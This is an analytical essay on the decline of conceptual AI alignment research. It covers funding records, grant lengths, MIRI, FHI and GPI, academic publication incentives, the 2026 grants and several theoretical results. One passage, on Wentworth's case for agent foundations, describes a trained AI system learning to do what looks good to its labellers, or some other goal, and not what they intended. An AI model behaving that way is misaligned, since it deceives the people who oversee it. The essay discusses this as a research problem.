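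American charities also have to file yearly tax returns, which give their income, spending and number of employees. The returns cover whole organisations, so MIRI's return for 2024 combines theory, policy and communications. They usually appear long after the year they describe. FHI and GPI, which were part of a university, filed none, and researchers who receive grants personally don't file them either. A sponsored project's money appears in its fiscal sponsor's return, so the half of Eisenstat's 2025 award paid through MIRI would look like MIRI's own income.

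Money that passes through more than one organisation is easy to count twice. Adding the SFF's records to MIRI's accounts would count that half of Eisenstat's award twice. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces about £5.6 million for the UK's Alignment Project, but the project's £27 million already includes that sum. The funder bulletin has the same problem, because some of the organisations it lists fund one another.

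Multi-year grants also distort the series. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was $3.75 million over three years. A database that records the full amount in 2017 shows nothing from that grant in the next two years, although MIRI could spend $1.25 million a year. Funding can therefore appear to surge in the year of a large grant and collapse afterward.

### Do the 2026 grants reverse the decline?

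The new money almost certainly ends any decline in funding for alignment theory as a whole. In its announcement of the Coefficient Giving grant, Resolution doesn't say how many years the guaranteed $108 million will last. It would provide $36 million a year over three years, or $21.6 million a year over five. Some of it will pay for experiments and computing power. Even if only a quarter went to theory over five years, that would be $5.4 million a year, about twice what the SFF recommended for all seven groups in 2025.

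The number of theorists has not yet risen to match, because Resolution began largely as a merger of existing groups. The Shallow Review counted the researchers from AISI under theory but Timaeus under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. If a later edition moves Timaeus's researchers into theory, the total will rise even if no one new has joined the field. If Resolution reaches its target of 40 to 80 staff and half of them are theorists, it will have 20 to 40 theorists, roughly as many as the smaller estimate for all alignment theory in 2025. The field could then nearly double by mid-2028 if few of the recruits come from other theory groups.

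The Alignment Project added less permanent capacity. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects, in subjects including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Many academics are evidently willing to work on alignment if funded. But not all the projects are theoretical, and academics often spend only part of their time on a grant, so 60 projects could mean far fewer than 60 FTE. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI also warns applicants that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Unless another funder takes over, some of this capacity will disappear when the grants end.

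Other new organisations had hardly started by the end of 2026. RESI began only in August. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it adds almost nothing to the figures for 2026.

Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers giving to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. A tiny fraction of that would transform alignment theory, but nobody has promised the field that money.

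The 2026 grants provide much less support for research under the other two definitions. None of the new organisations replaces FHI or GPI, and at Resolution, agent foundations is only one possible topic among many. Agent foundations would need almost 50 full-time researchers, at least four times as many as it has, to regain its 2020 share of 8% in a field the size of 2025's.

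## Did short grants and demands for visible progress cause the decline?

Short grants and demands for visible progress probably did not cause the two largest losses. MIRI had ample reserves and had received a series of multi-year grants when its leaders gave up on theory, and FHI closed with part of a large grant unspent. These pressures mainly affect independent theorists and very small groups, who may have to look for new funding every year. They may help explain why agent foundations has not recovered since 2024, though there is little direct evidence of how many projects they have stopped.

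### How the risk adds up

A project that depends on several grants in a row has to get through every decision to renew. If the project lasts T years, each grant lasts L years, and the chance of renewal is p each time, its chance of reaching the end is

p^(T/L − 1)

Suppose a six-year project has an 80% chance of being funded again at each renewal. With one-year grants it needs five renewals, so its chance of lasting six years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With three-year grants it needs only one renewal, so the chance is 80%.

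Grant applications also take time. If each one takes six weeks, a researcher on one-year grants spends 6 of every 52 weeks applying, compared with 6 of every 156 on three-year grants.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting six years | Working time spent on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 33% | 12% |
| 2 years | 2 | 64% | 6% |
| 3 years | 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 6 years | 0 | 100% | 2% |

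The 80% is only an illustration, and using it for every grant length favors long grants, because a funder may well be stricter about three more years than about one. The calculation also assumes that each renewal is independent of the last, but a funder who has renewed once often has reasons to do so again. If half of all projects were certain of renewal and the other half had a 60% chance each time, the average chance at the first renewal would still be 80%, but 54% of the projects on one-year grants would last six years instead of 33%.

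However, conceptual projects may be less likely than most to get funding in their early years, when they have little to show. A theorist who expects this can pick a smaller question that will produce a paper before the next deadline. Grant records won't show that the long project was dropped, because no funder had the chance to reject it.

### Why funders want to decide again

Renewal points let a funder move money out of failing work. Suppose a funder backs ten six-year projects at $100,000 a year each, and five of them are going to fail. If the funder can spot the failures after one year and stop paying, it frees $2.5 million of the $6 million. With three-year grants, it can't stop paying until the end of the third year and frees only $1.5 million, a difference of $1 million, or enough to fund another project for ten years.

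This only works if the funder can tell a failing project from a slow one. If yearly reviews were no better than chance and ended a fifth of the projects each time, they would on average cut more than three of the five good projects before the end. Frequent renewal therefore makes most sense for work that shows early whether it is succeeding, which long-horizon conceptual research usually doesn't.

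### What research on grants has found

The best-known evidence that long-term funding with tolerance for early failure changes research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, with similar scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project, typically for three to five years, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure when deciding whether to renew it.

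Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) began to support between 1993 and 1995, and followed them until 2006, according to the blog of the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). They compared these scientists with NIH-funded winners of prestigious early-career prizes, because HHMI chooses people who are already doing well and a comparison with ordinary biologists would have been misleading. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

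They estimate that the programme raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If Howard Hughes had only picked rising stars, we would not expect more of these poorly cited papers as well. The subjects of their papers also changed more after the appointment, which suggests they were taking more risks.

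The study can't separate the effect of grant length from that of the programme's other features. The Howard Hughes scientists also had more freedom, better feedback and a prestigious title. Even the NIH grants in the comparison typically lasted at least three years, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of relying on one-year grants.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length by asking 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant. The amount, between $100,000 and $2 million, and the length, between two and ten years, were both chosen at random. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list that included working faster and taking on riskier projects.

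Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. On the study's estimates, tripling a grant's length would cut the share who chose "increase speed" by about six percentage points, from an average of 36%. Longer grants also made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors on average. Untenured professors may face a career review long before the grant ends, so a longer grant doesn't protect them. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's length or size by 15–30%, about as much as a funder might realistically do, moved the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

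In a second experiment, professors said they would give up about $50,000 for each extra year of funding, on grants averaging about $780,000, so they cared much more about the amount than the duration. This preference was weaker among researchers whose work needs little capital and who can't easily raise money elsewhere, and both descriptions fit alignment theorists. Only about 3% of the professors contacted completed the survey, although they resembled the rest in funding and publications, and their choices about hypothetical grants may differ from the choices they would make with real money.

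The findings about tenure matter most for alignment. Independent theorists have no tenure and, unlike untenured professors, often have no salary apart from the grant. A three-year grant would make them more likely to still be in the field three years later, but it might not make them bolder if they expected to need publishable results by the end.

### How long do alignment grants last?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has often funded conceptual work with grants longer than a year. It gave AI Impacts and the Alignment Research Center two-year grants. Its largest grant to FHI was for three years, and its 2021 grant to GPI was meant to last four.

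Small funders matter more to independent theorists, but it is harder to establish how long their grants last. The SFF recommends grants in yearly rounds, and its 2025 award to AFFINE was enough to pay two researchers for one year. Without recent payout reports from the Long-Term Future Fund, it is hard to say how long its grants now last. Abram Demski, who was looking for 2027 funding during 2026, seems to be funded roughly one year at a time.

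### Did Open Philanthropy's doubts hold MIRI back?

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the clearest case of a funder asking conceptual researchers for evidence of progress. The reviewers found the papers unimpressive, but they also doubted the research agenda itself. The technical advisers generally did not think that solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

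MIRI replied in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* that the disagreement was partly about how hard alignment is. MIRI was pessimistic about aligning advanced systems without new methods that had a firmer theoretical basis than machine learning. A funder who didn't share this pessimism had less reason to fund a search for such methods, however much progress MIRI could demonstrate.

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. That decision probably slowed the growth of agent foundations when MIRI's leaders were most pleased with it. MIRI (2016) announced the smaller grant as one year of funding with "a strong chance of renewal". But Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

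Its support then grew quickly.

| Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | 1 year |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years |

Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in 2017 partly because of the outside praise for logical induction, and partly because it had by then funded other groups in the field and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) expected the next grant, together with what remained of the 2019 one, to cover about 60% of its budget for two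 years.

The funder demanded evidence of progress in 2016, but it later gave MIRI far more money while still sceptical. MIRI also did not act as if it had to look productive. In 2018 it stopped publishing most of its new research, and its grants grew anyway. It gave up its main research programme in December 2020, during the first year of its largest grant.

A field that depends on one donor faces a different risk, because the donor's priorities may change. Open Philanthropy's main source of money was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures left a handful of smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, to concentrate on work that its leaders believed in and had time to follow. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the field's heavy reliance on a single funder was a structural risk.

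Alignment theory was not among the areas known to have lost support, and MIRI's leaders had their own reasons for parting with the agent foundations team that June. The change may have mattered more for research like FHI's. Good Ventures declined to fund work on whether digital minds could have moral standing, and it did not say it was open to this and to some research on humanity's long-term future until October 2025. FHI had closed and GPI had wound down by then, so their former researchers were looking for new positions when funding for such work was harder to get.

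### What calls for proposals ask of theorists

The UK's Alignment Project invited theorists to apply. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. According to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, these areas included information theory, cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes to solve. UK AISI also welcomed projects on problems its agenda did not list.

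The application form was less suited to exploratory work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to list the five earlier results (such as publications, preprints or patents) most relevant to the proposed research, and to describe their deliverables and timeline in at most 500 words.

Reviewers then check that the plan has clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, that it will lead to "clear, tangible outputs", and that the team has the track record to carry it out. At the end, the institute reviews a final report to see whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes.

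A theorist can honestly meet some of these demands by promising, for example, to prove within twelve months that a definition works or explain why it doesn't. Either result would be a clear deliverable. But the applicant has to know at the start which definition to test, and finding that out may be most of the work.

The funding terms also favour established institutions. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases, so salaries usually have to be covered from other funds first. Applicants must belong to a university, nonprofit or company, so an independent theorist would need a host organisation.

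UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. Even with 24-month grants, a six-year project would need two renewals, and the programme may not run again. AISI did limit the time applicants wasted by requiring only a short proposal at first and asking just 101 applicants for a full one.

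Other calls leave little room for theory. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, to be used for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Someone working on the definition of agency has little use for these credits. These calls came after MIRI and FHI had stopped their work, so they can't have caused those losses, but they do affect who can take up the work now.

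### FHI's lesson about money

FHI's experience supports the case for long-term funding and for funding with fewer restrictions on topic. Sandberg concludes in the institute's final report that both are "more valuable than big funding". FHI looked highly productive in its early years, when it chased academic grants because it lacked unrestricted money. Its researchers produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this may have been work done to fulfil grants.

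Yet FHI gave its own researchers contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defends the short contracts, arguing that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so they let FHI take a chance on unusual people. He thinks they also discouraged careerists and attracted people who loved the work.

A researcher who started a six-year project on a three-year contract had about a 30% chance of an offer to stay. That is slightly worse than the 33% chance of getting through five yearly renewals with an 80% chance each. But Bostrom and a few others stayed for many years and could continue work on a question when a junior colleague left. An institute with long-term funding can therefore sustain long projects with most of its staff on short contracts, provided that a core group stays. Independent theorists have no such group, so their projects usually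 stop when their money runs out.

### Should researchers favour problems that are hard to explain?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that working on easily understood problems can do harm. Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see that it exists and are unlikely to release an AI system until someone has solved it. They overlook or don't understand illegible problems, so they may release a system while those remain unsolved. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

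Suppose companies will wait to release their systems until problem A is solved, which will take five years. Only a few theorists know about problem B, which will take four years to solve. If nothing changes, the theorists solve B in time. But if more researchers join the work on A and solve it in three years, companies release their systems before B is solved. Wei Dai concludes that making B legible is almost as good as solving it, because companies would then wait for both solutions.

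Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems despite obvious problems, solving those problems doesn't bring the release forward, and the argument is much weaker. Wei Dai answered that it still applies to whichever problems do delay a release. His answer keeps the argument valid but doesn't establish how many such problems there are.

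Another objection is that work on legible problems can be a stepping stone. Wei Dai attributes a version of this to Christiano, who defended work on making current models behave well as preparation for aligning much more capable ones. A reader also suggested that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it.

The most awkward reply for theorists came from a reader who said people may overlook some problems because they don't matter. The reader feared that the original argument would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples. Wei Dai gave a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One problem on the list is that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy if people rely on them for safety research. The same reader thought most philosophical problems could wait until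 people had built an advanced system that accepted correction. Wei Dai worries that whoever controls such a system might correct it in the wrong direction.

Most of Wei Dai's argument is about what people ought to work on, but one part could help explain the decline. Dai thinks that problems leaders can't see are often invisible to funders and researchers too, and so get neglected. That is plausible for a theorist who applies to a small fund with a few paragraphs explaining the work. It fits MIRI less well, since Open Philanthropy spent months trying to understand its research, stayed unconvinced, and funded it anyway.

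## Did publication-based careers cause the decline?

Publication-based careers probably did not cause the losses at MIRI, FHI or GPI. MIRI's researchers did not need academic posts, and GPI closed despite publishing very well. But the pressure to publish helps explain why universities have taken up so little of the work since. An academic who wants a permanent post has to publish often, in places that colleagues recognise, so a question that may take ten years and yield no theorem is a poor choice.

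### How academic careers reward frequent papers

Academics face a series of deadlines. A doctoral student usually has three to six years to finish, and a postdoctoral researcher often has a two- or three-year contract. A new professor in the United States has about six years before the university either grants tenure (a permanent post) or ends the appointment. At each stage a committee must compare people whose subjects it may not know well, and the length of a publication list is the easiest thing to compare. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats a saying about university administrators, "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. He describes students and young professors writing up the smallest result a conference will accept.

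*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, they published more each year until just before tenure. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in mathematics, economics and sociology. The academics also took more risks after tenure. About two thirds started at least one new topic, and their papers drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work, though a smaller share became highly cited. This shift was gradual, and Tripodi and colleagues warn that they can't show that tenure caused it.

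The pattern suggests that theorists with tenure can work on questions that take a long time to answer, but that before tenure they have to work on ones they can answer sooner. Their earlier work also shapes their later research, because almost everyone in the study kept working on at least one topic from before tenure.

A further problem is that no field treats research spanning philosophy, logic and computer science as its own. Logical induction takes its question from the philosophy of probability, its sentences and proofs from mathematical logic, and its limits on traders from the theory of computation. Philosophy reviewers may not follow the proofs, and computer science reviewers may not see why the question matters. Sandberg writes that funders, too, prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these.

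Still, some venues are open in principle. The 2027 call for papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, encourages papers that raise important new problems for theorists to study.

### How unusual papers fare

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether the usual measures of success undervalue new approaches. They tracked 14 years of citations to about a million articles published in 2001, in every scientific field. An article counted as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of the articles made any new pairing. Wang and colleagues (2016), summarising an earlier version of the study, called an article "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

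Highly novel articles appeared in less prestigious journals, with an impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles) 18% lower than for comparable articles with no new pairing. The novel articles' results also varied more. Their odds of being among the most-cited 1% after 14 years were 40% higher but still low. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

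The delay matters more for careers. In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years. A professor who publishes a highly novel article in the third year of a six-year tenure period will therefore face the tenure decision just before the article's advantage appears. Novel articles were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own, where the people deciding on a promotion usually work.

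These findings apply only loosely to conceptual alignment research. Pairs of cited journals are a crude measure of novelty, and a paper that gives a new definition of agency but cites only logic journals might score zero. The data also leave out everyone who worked on a hard question for years and published nothing. Nobody has measured the penalty for long conceptual work, which could be larger than the study suggests.

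### FHI's first years

In its first years, FHI faced the same pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. According to Sandberg, this pressure also affected whom it could hire, because outside academics sat on the appointment panels.

FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first 20 months and had another 32 in preparation. If Bostrom and his three salaried researchers wrote all 40, they averaged about six each per year. In its project on human enhancement, FHI produced the "deliverables" its grant required while trying to protect time for the questions it cared about. Sandberg quotes a commenter who feared that private donors would see the papers written for grants and decide not to give because of them, leaving FHI even more dependent on academic grants.

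But the same small group also did unusual research. In 2008 it published a book on global catastrophes and a technical report on how one might copy a human brain into a computer. Academic publishing later helped its AI research too. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and FHI's researchers responded partly by presenting papers at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make the subject credible.

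The pressure to publish also came at the wrong time to explain the decline. FHI felt it most in its early years, when it was growing, and much less after the success of *Superintelligence* brought in larger grants. Publication standards may still have contributed to FHI's closure, because the philosophers who controlled its appointments valued articles in prestigious journals more than FHI did.

### Forum posts as an alternative

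In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers now publish much of their theoretical work, grew out of it. Researchers can post there without a referee's approval or a home discipline. They can post a half-finished definition in the morning and have a counterexample by evening, whereas a journal may take a year to reply. Early objections are especially useful when the hard part is finding the right question.

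The same freedom makes posts nearly worthless on an academic CV. Nobody has to check a post before it appears, and a committee can't easily tell a careful one from a careless one. Readers who praise a post may already share the author's assumptions. Funders who judge applicants by academic standards, as the UK's Alignment Project did, have the same difficulty.

Forum posts sometimes reach the academic literature. In 2021 John Wentworth posted a discussion of the "good regulator theorem", a 1970 result that people often cite as proof that anything that can control a system must contain a model of it. Four years later, researchers at Google DeepMind cited Wentworth in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

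### An agent foundations question at a conference

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) points out that the 1970 theorem shows much less than its reputation suggests, since a controller that always took the same action could count as a "model" under it. The paper examines whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its world works.

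Their world has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with some probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how the agent acts on different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

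|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. We offer it two ways to succeed over a hundred presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If k is 50, a competent robot will choose "more than 50", and if k is 90, it will choose "at most 90". The value of k at which it switches reveals roughly how often the door opens, even if nobody can inspect the robot's internal workings. For a robot that does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.2), the formula gives these limits:

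| Longest goal the robot can handle (n) | Largest possible error in the 70% estimate |
|---|---|
| 11 steps | 23 percentage points |
| 101 steps | 7 percentage points |
| 1,001 steps | 2 percentage points |

An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned an accurate model. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at its task while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model.

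The result matters for safety because it might let people extract a capable agent's model of the world and use it to check the agent's plans. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where it can't. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

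This paper is evidence against the claim that agent foundations has no respectable venue. But it covers a part of the subject that suits a conference, with a theorem, an algorithm and an experiment. Its agent is outside a small, fixed world and chooses actions that affect it, the classical picture that Demski and Garrabrant wanted to replace. A researcher who spent years looking for a better picture without finding one would have had nothing to submit.

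### Does the explanation fit the closures?

If the need to publish had caused the decline, organisations without that need should have fared better. MIRI paid its own researchers and didn't need them to publish, yet its leaders gave up on theory. GPI did the kind of work that academic careers reward, and it still closed.

Career incentives better explain what happened after MIRI's agent foundations team broke up in 2024. No university department took over the programme, so a young mathematician who wanted to join the team's former members would have had to give up most of the normal route to a permanent job. We don't know how many people chose another subject for that reason, because nobody seems to have surveyed them. Many academics applied to the Alignment Project, but most could do so without leaving fields where they already publish.

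### What changed in 2026

In 2026 AI made theorems and papers much easier to produce, and theoretical computer scientists began to change how they judge one another. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. Two months earlier, Feige (2026) had noted in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers written almost entirely by AI, and good enough for major conferences, were becoming more common.

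The organisers of STOC 2027 worried that authors would submit important results without understanding them. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, they limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to *Author Video Instructions*. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

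These limits don't affect slow researchers, since someone who finishes one paper every few years will never have five to submit in a single round. A stricter rule at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows only one submission from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference. That rule would apply to a theorist who has spent ten years publishing only on forums, but one submission may well be enough for them.

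Changes to hiring could matter more. Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory professors who want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Suppose one candidate has written twelve short papers in six years and another has spent all six on a single, better paper. The proposal would reduce the first candidate's numerical advantage from twelve papers against one to three against one, and give the committee more time to recognize the quality of the second candidate's work.

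The proposal doesn't help someone who worked on a question and got no result. If a slow project has a one-in-five chance of yielding a result each year, the chance of no result after six years is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Candidates may still list any number of works from before July 2026, so a long publication record will keep its value for some time.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few selected publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did so. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, however, siddevic doubts that the number of ordinary papers has entirely lost its value as a sign of a candidate's quality.

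Good concepts may also become more valuable as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, draw on the mathematician Terence Tao's argument that journals, prizes and careers developed when proofs were scarce. Now that AI can supply proofs, they expect insight, new concepts and explanation to become the centre of mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose messages Aaronson quotes, imagines a future that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. That would suit conceptual alignment researchers, but universities would have to reward such ideas, and they have less practice at judging definitions than theorems. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges universities to state in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work they will value.

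There may be few academic jobs to compete for. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), universities with healthy finances are still hiring theorists, but many others have reduced or frozen hiring. The post advises candidates to discuss AI in their research and teaching statements, which should be easy for alignment theorists.

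## Did the work stop looking promising?

By 2020, well-informed researchers had good reasons to doubt that agent foundations would help with the AI systems companies were building. The theory had little connection to neural networks, developers used none of its results, and time seemed short. Language models then gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. These reasons weigh more heavily against MIRI's programmes than against alignment theory in general, and nobody has shown that either was bound to fail.

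### Does the theory apply to trained systems?

Agent foundations researchers start by asking how an ideal reasoner should think. But developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what a network does. Nothing in this procedure makes the network reason like the ideal. A correct theory of ideal reasoning might therefore be no help to a developer trying to understand or change a particular network.

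Open Philanthropy's technical advisers raised this worry in 2016, and others shared it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined DeepMind, had less faith than MIRI in crisp formal descriptions of intelligence and in anyone's ability to prove an AI system safe. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues more bluntly, in a criticism of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that because almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", progress in alignment probably will too.

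Nate Soares of MIRI gave a similar history in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Early AI researchers tried to develop a working theory of cognition and failed, and most of their successors build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. But he still hoped for a science of artificial minds and thought that people who study the insides of networks were laying part of its foundation.

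In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee denied that deep learning had undermined Eliezer Yudkowsky's position. The employee said that Yudkowsky had never relied on a particular design of AI, and that training makes matters worse because developers understand the result less well. This reply supports the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but it gives little support to the research programme, because a theory of how to build a transparent agent is useful only if developers build one or if someone can connect the theory to the systems they do build.

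John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that some of the theory is necessary whatever the training method. Suppose people label an AI system's actions as good or bad and train it to do the good ones. The system may learn to do what looks good to people, or it may learn some other goal that happened to match the labels during training. Both faults are hard to see at first and get worse as the system becomes better at pursuing its target. Developers therefore need definitions that still hold when a very capable system is looking for gaps in them.

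Wentworth's example of such a definition comes from electronic security. A device leaks a radio signal, and its designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signal inside. Suppose that the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the secret is also 0. Mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another, and here it is about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the designers reduce it to zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the leak.

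Wentworth calls definitions of this quality "True Names" and wants them for concepts such as goals, optimisation and human values. Wentworth shows why such definitions would be valuable, but does not show that people can find them in time or that nothing weaker would be enough. Wentworth admits that markets and some unbreakable codes worked before anyone could prove why. But people also made disastrous mistakes with both, and they might not get a second chance with a very powerful AI system.

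### Theory that does connect with neural networks

Some theorists begin with neural networks and look for mathematics that describes them. Singular learning theory, which Timaeus works on, measures how tightly the training data constrain a network. A network's loss is a score for its errors, so lower is better. Take all the settings of the parameters whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained network's, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume behaves roughly like

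V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings do the job about equally well.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead (u + v)², only the sum of the parameters matters, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip around the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so halving ε leaves 71% of the area, and λ is ½.

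The theory implies that an idealised Bayesian learner will eventually favour the solution with the lower λ when two solutions fit the data equally well. With n training examples, the odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. If the difference is 2 and there are 1,000 examples, the odds are about a million to one.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used this idea to influence which of two algorithms a network learned. Wang and Murfet trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to recognise valid strings of brackets. A network could solve the task by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both algorithms scored perfectly on the training data, but only the first rejects a string such as ")(". Wang and Murfet worked out how each training example affected the λ of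 each solution, changed the mix of examples accordingly, and trained new networks. The share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as intended.

They also targeted the circuit that continues repeated sequences, using a language model with 3 million parameters. They made the circuit form sooner by giving certain pieces of text more weight, and delayed or prevented its formation by giving them less.

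The bracket experiment is a small version of a central alignment problem, in which two systems behave identically during training but only one does what the developer wanted afterwards. It is also a very easy version, because the researchers already knew both algorithms. The method assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions an ideal Bayesian learner would favour, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

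Tests on larger models have given more mixed results. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied all 144 components of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at 154 points in its training. For each component, they measured how sharply the model's predictions changed when they altered the component's parameters, and how much the model relied on the component to match brackets. The two measures tended to change together, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

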